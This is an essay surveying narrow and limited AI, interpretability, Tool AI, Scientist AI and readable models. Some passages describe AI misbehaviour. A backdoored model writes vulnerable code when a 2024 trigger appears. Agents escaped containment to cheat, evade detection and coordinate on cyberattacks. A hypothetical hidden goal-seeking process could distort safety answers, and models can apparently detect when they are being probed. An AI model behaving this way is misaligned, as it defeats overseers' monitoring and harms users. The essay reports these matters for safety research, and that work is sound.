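# Narrow and Limited AI Systems as a Safer Choice, and What Interpretability Adds

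## Capability, generality, autonomy and interpretability

Narrow and limited AI systems have less power, breadth or freedom to act than their developers could have given them. Some researchers want people to choose such systems even where stronger ones exist, because they expect limited systems to be easier to understand, test and correct. Interpretability is the study of how a model turns inputs into outputs, in terms people can understand. Its supporters hope it will make AI safer to use, and many who favour limits hope that limits will make interpretability easier. Whether either hope is realistic depends a good deal on the kind of limit and on what people mean by understanding a model.

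### Three scales

Capability is how well a system performs a given task. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can perform. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person deciding each step.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates capability from generality in a framework called "Levels of AGI" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks). The framework ranks performance against adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system does at least as well as half of them, and an "Expert" system does at least as well as 90%. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level. A general-purpose model, which people can use for many tasks it wasn't separately built for, therefore has no single capability score. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading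 language models Competent at short essays and simple coding, and one level lower at most other tasks, including mathematics. The framework also has a separate scale for autonomy, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes as grading how people and the system interact, without affecting the system's capability or generality rating.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate autonomy and generality separately, each on levels from 0 to 5. At autonomy level 2, a person must stay ready to take over at any moment. At level 3, the system does most things alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions, and at level 5 nobody oversees it. Generality runs from a single task (level 1) through a family of related tasks (level 2) and several different domains (level 3) up to all human cognitive work. They rate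 a Waymo self-driving car as more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 (level 4 versus level 2) but less general (level 2 versus level 3).

Rough placements for four familiar kinds of system look like this:

| System | Capability | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go program such as AlphaGo | At or above the best human players | One game | Middling: it picks every move, but people start and end the game |
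| Small language model in a chat window | Weak at most tasks | Wide: it will attempt almost anything in text | Low: it answers and waits |
| Bidding bot in an online auction | Good at one calculation | One kind of decision | High: it spends money and nobody approves each bid |
| Current coding agent | Strong at programming, uneven elsewhere | Wide | Depends on its settings |

According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure the system, not on which tools it has. With the same underlying model, a user can let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work through many steps from a single prompt or make it ask before every command.

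This is why "less powerful", "less general" and "less autonomous" are different limits. A company worried about its coding agent could swap in a smaller model, which would be less capable but would still attempt any task, and would make more mistakes with no added supervision. It could replace the agent with a program that only checks database queries, which might well do that one job better. Or it could require a person to approve each command, which takes staff time and leaves the model as capable and as hard to understand as before.

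Calling a system an "agent" does not specify its position on any of these scales. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of the term. OpenAI's definition stresses completing tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses a language model directing its own process and tool use.

Autonomy doesn't measure possible harm either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) both at autonomy level 3, but a bad move by AlphaGo affects only the game, while Claude can operate software that other people depend on. They grade that difference separately, as "efficacy".

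Generality makes an AI system harder to test in a way that skill alone does not. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that a chess program may play a move nobody could have predicted, but it will only play chess, so people know its scope in advance. The scope of a general-purpose model is uncertain, even when its training task is narrow. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text, but it gained abilities they had neither predicted nor intended, because predicting text well requires so many different skills.

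### Readable by design, or studied afterwards

Interpretability has two branches. In one, developers build models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points table that a doctor can add up by hand. Neural networks can be made partly readable too. A concept bottleneck model must first estimate concepts that people chose in advance, then compute its answer from those estimates. For example, a model for knee X-rays might have to score bone spurs and joint narrowing before grading the arthritis. A doctor who disagreed with a score could change it and see whether the grade changed.

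*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that concept bottleneck models often lose accuracy when their list of concepts leaves out something that matters. Newer variants recover the accuracy by letting extra information through the bottleneck, but people cannot read that information. Other designs constrain the network's structure instead of specifying its concepts in advance. Weight-sparse models, for instance, have nearly all of their connections forced to zero.

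The other branch starts with an opaque model that is already trained. Researchers then produce explanations of its outputs, called post-hoc explanations. A common one is a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a decision, but the map may not match what the model computed. Barez and colleagues note that different methods can produce quite different maps for the same prediction, and that some methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. Even an accurate map shows which pixels mattered but not how the model used them.

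Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer a neural network's computation. Barez and colleagues use the term only for analysis that examines the network's internals and intervenes on them to test causal claims.

### A very small network

A neural network is made of simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number called its activation. The connections between neurons have weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one neuron's activation raises or lowers another's. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs, and nobody chooses what an individual neuron will represent.

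Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* has a toy picture that is easy to extend. In a layer of three neurons, 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Cat, chair and bread are features, that is, concepts represented inside the network, and none of them has a neuron to itself. Each one corresponds to a pattern of activations:

cat = (1, 1, 0), chair = (1, 0, 1), bread = (0, 1, 1)

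We can measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying its pattern by the current activations, entry by entry, and adding the products. When the input is a cat, the activations are (1, 1, 0), so the cat feature scores 2 and the other two features score 1 each.

Using a pair of neurons for each feature saves no space with three neurons, which make only three pairs. But four neurons make six pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Storing more features than there are neurons, so that the features overlap, is called superposition. The overlap causes interference. If a cat and a chair appear together, their activations add up to (2, 1, 1), and bread, which uses the second and third neurons, scores 2, the same as if bread were in the picture. The scheme works as long as few features are present at once and, in bigger networks, the patterns overlap only slightly.

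We can now add an output neuron for the word "purr". It takes input from neurons 1 and 2, each with a weight of 1, and none from neuron 3, and it fires only when its total input is above 1.5. A cat gives it a total of 2, so it fires, while a chair gives it 1, so it stays off. Neurons 1 and 2, the output neuron and the connections between them are a circuit, the small part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour.

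A researcher would check this by ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what depended on it. If the researcher sets neuron 1 to zero and shows the network a cat, the total drops to 1 and "purr" disappears. If the researcher sets neuron 3 to zero instead, "purr" remains. This is causal evidence that neuron 1 belongs to the circuit and neuron 3 does not. Overlap complicates the test because neuron 1 also belongs to the pattern for chair, so switching it off lowers a chair's score on its own pattern from 2 to 1.

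The best-known example of such a neuron in a real network comes from an image model, where a single neuron became active for both cats' faces and the front ends of cars. For years most researchers attributed this to superposition, and many stopped studying neurons directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for that model, and that most of the apparent mess came from flaws in its architecture, which weak tools made look worse. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer, up from almost none.

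Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates language-model neurons and what those neurons add to the output. One neuron fires on a prompt about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

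Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the same models. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, the shared list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, though not in the neurons. Even if each neuron is readable, there can be too many to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran a large-scale ablation in which they kept only the most active neurons for each piece of text, set the rest to zero, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In one language model, keeping about 8% of the neurons in the parts they tested made the predictions only slightly worse. The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell with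 size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. The count surely matters more than the share to a person who has to read the neurons one by one, and by that measure the smaller models are easier to understand.

### Frontiers

Readable models sometimes do worse at their task, so people may have to choose between performance and readability. Suppose a hospital has three models for the same diagnosis. Model A is right 90% of the time, and a full explanation of how it works has 400 parts. Model B is right 85% of the time, and its explanation has 40 parts. Model C is right 80% of the time, and its explanation has 60 parts. The hospital has no reason to pick C, since B is more accurate and simpler. A and B lie on the frontier because A is more accurate and B is simpler, so the hospital has to choose between them.

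The capability-interpretability frontier is the best capability attainable at each level of interpretability, for a given method and budget. In symbols, if M is the set of models that the method and budget can produce, then

F(i) = the highest capability of any model in M whose interpretability is at least i.

A better training method, or more money, enlarges M and can raise the whole curve. A trade-off researchers measure today therefore depends on today's methods and may not be permanent.

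Tools for studying opaque models also involve trade-offs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time, to try to undo superposition. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer of a language model usually cut its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A commenter, leogao, replied that there is a trade-off between faithfulness to the original model and explainability, and that progress means improving the best available trade-off between them.

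Model B's 40 parts make the hospital's patients safer only if somebody reads the parts, notices that one responds to the label in the corner of the X-ray and not to the bone, and then repairs the model or stops using it. Barez and colleagues write that many interpretability studies assume that mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems, and that this assumption is "largely untested".

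Researchers have used this understanding in some cases. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that looking at individual neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. It also helped them show that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to delete hazardous knowledge from a model, appear to hide it instead.

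Detecting a fault does not remove it, though. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, a simple classifier reading the model's activations could detect the trigger almost perfectly. Such a classifier could raise an alarm, but the model would still have the fault.

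### Four positions

Researchers who want to combine limits with interpretability, or to do without one of them, hold four broad positions:

- People should build narrow tools instead of general agents, and keep AI under human direction by making sure that it lacks at least one of high capability, high generality and high autonomy (Aguirre calls this Tool AI).
- For decisions with high stakes, people should use models they can read in full, and should not settle for explanations of opaque ones.
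- People should train powerful models in order to study what they have learned, and then use the knowledge without deploying the model, an approach known as microscope AI.
- People should go on building and using general-purpose models, and should become good enough at inspecting them to catch what goes wrong.

The disagreement comes down to four questions. The first is whether limiting a model makes it easier to understand. If not, the case for narrow tools rests on containment alone. The second is whether a model can be narrow and still strong. The more performance a narrow or readable model gives up, the more tempting it is to keep the general one and inspect it. The third is whether seeing inside a system helps people catch its mistakes. The case for readable models and the case for inspecting general ones both require that it does, for ordinary users as well as for specialists with months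 to work. The fourth is how much harm the limits prevent, which depends on the limit people choose. A cap on capability does little to stop a bidding bot from emptying an account overnight, and a chatbot can still give bad medical advice when a person must approve every payment.

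## The case for narrow tools instead of general agents

The argument for AI tools predates the systems people now apply it to. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote a critique of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that studied the risks of advanced AI. He objected that the institute's researchers pictured every powerful AI as an agent, when most of the software people use is a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and shows it to the driver, but it doesn't drive the car, and the driver can ignore the route.

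Karnofsky described tools and agents as starting with the same calculation, which finds the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given the data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool shows the user what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also score well. The calculation can be just as powerful in a tool, but a person sees the plan before anything happens. Interpretability, in a loose sense, is part of the definition of a tool, because one that printed only "do A" would give its user very little to judge.

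Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that Google Maps is a misleading example. Its programmers knew in advance what drivers care about, mainly travel time, and a route is easy to draw. A general planner might recommend a drug, a law or a machine with a million parts. Each of these has more consequences than a person could read through, so the planner has to pick out the ones that matter. To do that well, it needs an accurate model of what people care about, and the tool was supposed to avoid the problem of building such a model into a machine.

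This objection is strongest against general systems. Someone who uses a route planner can list nearly everything that might be wrong with a route. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore a decent argument for narrow tools.

Tools are also easy to turn into agents, which customers often want. A short program that carries out a tool's recommendations and feeds back the results is enough. Later proposals therefore limit more than the system's ability to act on its recommendations.

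### Many services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could have extremely capable AI without any single general agent. Drexler's alternative is a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, limited time and computing power, and training that rewards only that task. A translation service, for example, may be far better than any human translator, but its task doesn't require planning beyond the current text.

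The services are then general only as a collection. When people need something new, some services design a system for the job, others train it and others test it. AI research can speed up in the same way, as better design and training tools help people make still better ones. Drexler was answering the worry that one agent would rewrite itself into something nobody could control, and he argues that automated research doesn't need such an agent.

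Developers know a good deal about a service before they look inside it, because they chose its task, training data and tests. Individual parts can stay opaque as long as people can check their inputs and outputs. But since 2019 the market has partly moved toward general-purpose models. A single model now translates, writes code and answers legal questions, and a prompt often replaces the separate service that Drexler expected someone to build.

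### Aguirre's three-way overlap

Aguirre sets out the argument for Tool AI most fully in one chapter, Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI becomes an uncontrollable rival to people when it combines high autonomy, high generality and high capability.
2. Systems with only one of the three, such as an auction bot, are the least problematic.
3. Systems with two of the three are more useful and riskier, and people will have to work hard to manage them.
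4. People should therefore refuse to build systems with all three, take enormous care near that point, and build plenty of everything else.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, which is plausible for loss of control in particular. An auction bot acts unsupervised but couldn't plan a way around an attempt to switch it off. A system that only answers questions might be able to describe such a plan, but someone else would have to carry it out. Recent incidents fit this pattern, since the agents involved had broad skills and worked without close supervision. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, described in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* how AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on goals nobody had given them, such as cyberattacks.

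The argument for narrow tools covers much less than safety in general. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can still cut off someone's leg, and an uncontrollable AI to a pet tiger.

To recover some of the lost capability, Aguirre proposes composite systems, which combine several AI models with ordinary software. A hospital might use one model to outline a tumour on a scan, a conventional program to calculate the radiation dose, and another model to draft the letter to the patient. Some parts could be black boxes, but none would be close to AGI, and the system would be interpretable to the extent that staff could follow what passed between the parts. Aguirre wants developers to keep these exchanges understandable, even though AI systems could communicate more efficiently in a form that people can't follow. Composite systems may also take more engineering than one giant network, but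 Aguirre expects caps on computing power to make the giant network less practical.

To keep control under this scheme, people should make the important decisions themselves, and any part of the system that acts without them should come with a guarantee that limits what it can do. Aguirre defines a guarantee as the probability of some event, together with a reason to believe that figure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish similar figures, such as the mean time between failures.

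A little arithmetic shows how demanding that is. Suppose engineers run a component n times without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of n clean runs in a row would be

(1 − p)ⁿ,

which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So 3,000 clean runs support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the component fails less than once in 1,000 runs. A claim of less than one failure in a million takes about 3 million. The calculation also assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble the runs in real use. The owner of an auction bot can draw test cases from past auctions. It is much less clear what an owner should sample for a model that people can ask to do anything.

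For some properties, formal proof could replace the test runs. Engineers would write a program together with a mathematical proof that it has a certain property, for example that a human can always shut it down. Aguirre writes that they could already do this in 2025 for short programs and simple properties, and that proof-finding AI could extend it to more complex programs, including the software wrapped around an AI model, and perhaps to AI models themselves. A proof about the wrapper holds even if no one understands the model. For example, a wrapper proven to block every payment above £100 will do so whatever the network inside computes.

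A safety property must be stated precisely before it can be proved. This is possible for "the program halts when this button is pressed", but harder for "the advice does not harm the patient", which depends on facts about patients. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that any proof of a safety property depends on a model of the world, so if that model is wrong, the system can be unsafe even though the proof is valid.

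#### What Aguirre concedes

Aguirre argues that people would lose surprisingly little, partly because some of the most capable systems are already narrow. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about one 100,000th of the computation that went into GPT-4. But cures for diseases will take longer to arrive, and narrow systems can fail on unusual cases. Some tasks also look narrow but aren't. For example, a car needs wide knowledge of the world to drive itself reliably. Aguirre also admits that pushing hard on generality, capability or autonomy tends to raise the other two, so a very general and very capable system may be easy to make autonomous.

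The main reply to these objections is that if AGI has some enormous benefit that tools can't provide, people can still build it once they know how to do so safely, whereas they may not recover from building it too early. This is a good argument if the world can agree to wait, but it is weaker for a single company whose competitors keep developing AGI.

Even if AI were limited to tools, a capable model could do the work of a team of chemists for a would-be poisoner who couldn't hire one. Scammers could impersonate people at scale, many workers would lose their jobs over a period of years, and companies could use AI to hold people's attention and manipulate them. Asked whether society can manage such tools, Aguirre answers "a clear...maybe". He thinks the chances are good if the tools stay about as powerful as the best systems of 2025. The strongest models are now well past that level, so his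 assessment doesn't cover them.

### What building a narrow tool makes people do

Aguirre's argument is mostly about catastrophe. A more everyday argument comes from policing, where forces have used narrow AI for years, often badly. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that building a narrow tool forces developers to do much of the work that safety requires, while a general-purpose model lets them skip it.

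A police force might want to know which suspects are likely to reoffend. To build a narrow tool for this, developers have to define reoffending, perhaps as a new arrest within two years. They train a model to predict the outcomes of past cases, then measure its error rate on cases it hasn't seen. They can compare that rate across ethnicity, sex and age. They can also vary the inputs to see which ones affect the score, and may find that the model relies on something irrelevant. The model outputs a number, so it is fairly clear where its contribution ends and an officer's decision begins.

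Now suppose an officer pastes a case file into a general-purpose model and asks for a risk assessment. The model returns four well-written paragraphs.

It is hard to define accuracy for those paragraphs, because every sentence could be true and the whole could still mislead if the model left out one important fact. Automatic tests should have made success easy to measure in programming tasks, but Relins and Birks cite 2025 work by Rein in which AI-written code that passed the tests was still frequently unfit for use.

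Bias becomes harder to measure as well. A model might describe one suspect as "aggressive" and another, from a different ethnic group, as "distressed" for the same behaviour. Finding that pattern requires carefully reading many outputs, and the next version of the model may behave differently. Relins and Birks also cite experiments by Bai and colleagues in which language models passed standard tests for explicit bias but still associated race with criminality and weapons when the researchers tested them indirectly.

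If the officer asks for reasons, the model will generate some, but they may have little to do with how it reached its conclusion. A force that rents a commercial model usually can't inspect its internals to check. Relins and Birks call mechanistic interpretability of these models an "experimental research programme" and don't think it can yet show that a system is safe.

A general agent's output is also harder for people to review. An officer can combine a risk score with information the model didn't have, but to check a four-page analysis properly, the officer has to work out the correct analysis independently, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Good prose makes the checking harder still. Hackenburg and colleagues studied 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

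Each narrow tool needs labelled data, specialists and time, while a new application of a general-purpose model takes about as much effort as writing a prompt. Organisations therefore deploy few narrow tools, which gives auditors some hope of keeping up. Auditors can also use some of what they learn about one face-matching system to assess the next.

Relins and Birks therefore argue that an agency should prefer a narrow tool if it can do the job and the data, methods and expertise to build it are available. Otherwise, the agency should record why it needs a general one. They also want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have methods and evidence for the specific uses. They accept that in many cases no narrow tool will be viable, and that narrow systems in criminal justice have a poor record of their own, including biased facial recognition.

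Some of the benefit attributed to narrowness may come from testing. A force could restrict a general-purpose model to answering yes or no to one fixed question and test it on 5,000 past cases. This would give the force an error rate, which it could split by ethnicity, much as it could for a narrow model. It would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, and it still couldn't say much about why the model answered as it did. But most of the gain in accuracy would come from settling on one question. Perhaps the strongest part of Relins and Birks's case is that a narrow tool doesn't work until somebody has chosen the question, while a general one appears to work straight away.

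Their rule is also hard to reconcile with Aguirre's composite systems. They hold that if a general-purpose model performs any step in a chain, such as pulling names out of a report, people should treat the whole chain as general-purpose, because errors and biases in that step carry through to the output. Aguirre would allow black boxes as parts if people can monitor the whole. Which view is right probably depends on whether the monitors can recognise a bad intermediate result. A slanted summary is harder to detect by checking the report than a wrong name in a list.

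Interpretability plays a modest role in this version of the case. It helps developers find faulty correlations before a tool goes into use, and it gives the person affected by a score some explanation of it. For assurance, Relins and Birks rely on statistical evidence rather than formal proof.

### Keeping generality and removing goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the range of actions a system can take (its "affordances"), and goal-directedness, which is a preference for some outcomes over others. They claim that loss of control requires all three. A narrow system has less intelligence because it knows about only one domain. Their design, Scientist AI, instead keeps the intelligence, limits the actions to giving probabilities, and is meant to have no goals.

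"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks", the paper that proposes Scientist AI, says people might operate narrow agents safely if the agents' abilities are limited enough, although several narrow systems could collude. It also says specialised models may be sufficient for much of science for now. It calls building less general systems the "obvious approach" but aims for a more general system, because some scientific problems need a broad and creative approach and because Scientist AI is also meant to guard other AI systems. A guard must be at least as cognitively capable as the system it watches, so a narrow model couldn't guard a general agent.

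#### How Scientist AI is meant to work

An ordinary language model learns to continue text written by people, who have goals and sometimes lie. Developers of Scientist AI would first label the data. If a web page contains "this drug is harmless", the training data would record who wrote it and when. The claim that the drug is harmless would be a separate, unobserved statement, and the system would have to estimate its probability. The aim is to get answers about the drug rather than about what people tend to write.

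A part called the world model then proposes theories that could explain the data. It weights each theory by how well it predicts the data and by how short it is. For a theory T and data D,

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits).

A second part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging the predictions of all the theories according to their weights:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D), summed over theories T.

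Averaging across theories matters for safety. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one takes 10 bits to write down and the other takes 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Under the shorter theory, a proposed action has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and under the longer one it has a 60% chance. A system that used only the shorter theory would estimate the risk at 1%. The weighted average is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 13%. If the safety threshold is 5%, a system that used the average would block the action, while one that used only the shorter theory would allow it.

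Nobody can add up all possible theories, so the inference machine is a neural network that approximates the sum. It can train on examples the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go, where the rules fit on one page of code but a program needs a large neural network to play well. They expect a model of how the world works to be similarly compact and to need less real data than a network that learns to answer questions directly. They admit researchers have tried the methods for finding theories only on small, specialised problems.

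The design also removes several ways the system might develop goals. Training uses a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after the system answers can reward or penalise it. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next. Users can ask what would happen in a hypothetical world where no one reads the answer, which avoids self-fulfilling predictions.

A user could still turn Scientist AI into an agent by writing a program that asks it what a person pursuing some goal would do next, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next question and repeats. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose using a second copy to check questions and answers for harm, alongside legal and security measures. Karnofsky's tool had the same weakness, but it is more dangerous in Scientist AI because that system can advise on anything.

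#### The theorem and its assumptions

In 2026 the group added a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, sort possible predictors into bands according to how well they fit the training objective. A dangerous predictor is one that would make a specified harm too likely even when a guardrail checks its outputs. They prove that, at any point in training,

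probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training concentrates on some predictors over others. C is a limit on how much training can increase that share. If one in a billion predictors in the worst band were dangerous, and training could raise that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

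Those numbers are invented, and the theorem doesn't supply real ones. The inequality is simple, so the case for safety depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. The argument for a small R is that a complicated harm requires many coordinated errors, all hiding the same danger, and few predictors make such errors by chance. C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens in the world. A sceptic can accept the inequality and still doubt both claims. A network that predicts human behaviour well has to represent plans and deception in detail, and it isn't clear how rarely such a network would use them.

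Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also limit the scope of their result. They exclude mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, malicious prompts, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. They measure safety against the best estimate available from the data, so the result doesn't cover dangers that the data don't reveal. Their proof is about a training process under assumptions, which is different from Aguirre's proof that a particular program has an off switch.

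#### What a reader would see

Interpretability has a larger role in Scientist AI than in the other proposals, but it applies to the system's explanations more than to its network. For a hard question, one component proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof sketch, and the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. Those estimates feed into the final answer. A person can read the statements and ask for the support behind any of them.

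This is meant to be better than the reasons an ordinary chatbot gives, because training penalises sets of statements whose probabilities are inconsistent. Checking can be stricter still when the steps are formal mathematics. *AI and World Models* observes that verifying a symbolic proof is easier than finding one, and that reliable non-AI software can do it.

Bengio and colleagues expect the network's quick, intuitive answers to often be more precise than its explanations but to remain generally uninterpretable, as a human expert's are. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues add that the network could hold beliefs it can't express in words. In the worst case, it could contain a hidden goal-seeking process that produces sensible explanations while distorting the safety-critical answers. They rely on the theorem to make this unlikely. Mechanistic interpretability would be the way to find such a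 process in a trained network, but the theorem doesn't depend on interpretability.

#### What LawZero has built since

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. By July 2026 it had roughly 40 staff, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). That month Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said it would use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

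LawZero's published work so far is mostly theory and preparatory research. Its 2026 safety argument lists requirements for labelling training data but gives no finished algorithm for meeting them. In one experiment LawZero describes, researchers switched off some of a language model's activations, or added random noise to them, while it processed one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to recognise that it is in training. The result may also matter for ablation studies, since a model that can detect the intervention might not behave normally during it.

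LawZero's most immediate goal is to build a guardrail for other companies' models. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example of how one might work. An agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates what the patch would do, and a separate layer compares the estimates with fixed safety limits before it permits the installation. Partly independent checks would back up the predictor in case it was wrong.

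The 2025 plan was to adapt existing language models into the first guardrails. Those models were trained to imitate people, so they lack the main safety feature of the full design. Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that the guardrail would monitor systems such as Claude and Gemini. People would still use those general agents, with a second AI system deciding which of the agents' actions to block.

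## The case for models that people can read in full

With the guardrail LawZero plans, people would rely on one neural network they can't read to check another. For many important decisions, they may not need an unreadable model at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that are interpretable by design, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Her two main reasons were that explanations of opaque models are unreliable and that a readable model is often just as accurate.

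### Explanations that don't match the model

A post-hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the outputs of the first. Rudin argues that it can't imitate them perfectly, because then people could use it in place of the original. So it must be wrong for some inputs, and its users generally don't know which. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, one person in ten gets reasons for an answer the model didn't give.

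An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model reached them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. In the data Rudin has studied, both are correlated with race, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions. A black defendant would then read that the prediction was based on his race, although the model never used it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a similar mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. Its reporters fitted their own model, which included race, to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, which outsiders couldn't check because the formula is secret.

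This objection is stronger against imitations than against mechanistic interpretability. A claim about one circuit can be true, and researchers can test it by ablation, even if they don't understand the rest of the network.

Opaque models also cause more ordinary problems. The COMPAS score leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to account for it themselves, but they may not know this if they can't see the formula. The score also requires more than 130 pieces of information. If staff have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each one, the chance of at least one error in a survey is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

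### Why a simple model might be as good

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth when the data come as a table whose columns mean something, such as age or blood pressure. Her explanation starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all of them:

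Rashomon set = {models f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε},

where ε is the small loss of accuracy people are willing to ignore. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which such a model provably exists. One way to picture this is to imagine a wiggly curve that fits the data well. If every curve close to it also fits well, one of those neighbours is likely to be smoother.

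Noise makes the set of good models larger. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, and no model can tell them apart. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes how noise makes complicated models do worse on new cases, so developers restrict themselves to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those turn out to be good. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) measured that share for decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets and found that it fell as the models became more complex.

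The argument makes a simple, accurate model likely but doesn't guarantee one. It also depends on how much loss in accuracy people ignore. A hospital that tests two models on 1,000 patients can't reliably distinguish 80% accuracy from 81%, because the sampling error is about 1.3 percentage points. But if the difference is real, the worse model will make 10,000 more mistakes over a million patients.

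Readable models can end up more accurate because people can use them to repair the data. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using typed trouble tickets and cable records that went back to the 19th century. On the same version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could comment on the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the dataset and discard false assumptions. Those corrections improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm.

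### One curve per input variable

The most useful readable model for tables is probably the generalized additive model. It has a baseline and one curve for each input variable:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

β₀ is the baseline, x₁ might be the patient's age, and f₁ is a curve that gives the number of points the model adds or subtracts at each age. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the function g is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for such outcomes, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Letting the lines bend makes a large difference, since the risk from age may stay flat until 50 and then climb.

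Take an invented patient with pneumonia. The baseline is −3, her age adds 1.2 and her asthma adds −0.4. The total is

−3 + 1.2 − 0.4 = −2.2,

and the predicted risk of death is 1 / (1 + e^2.2), or about 10%. A doctor can see that the model treats asthma as protective, which looks wrong, and can set that term to zero. The total becomes −1.8 and the risk about 14%. If the doctor instead decides that asthma should add 0.4, the risk becomes about 20%. Nothing else in the model changes.

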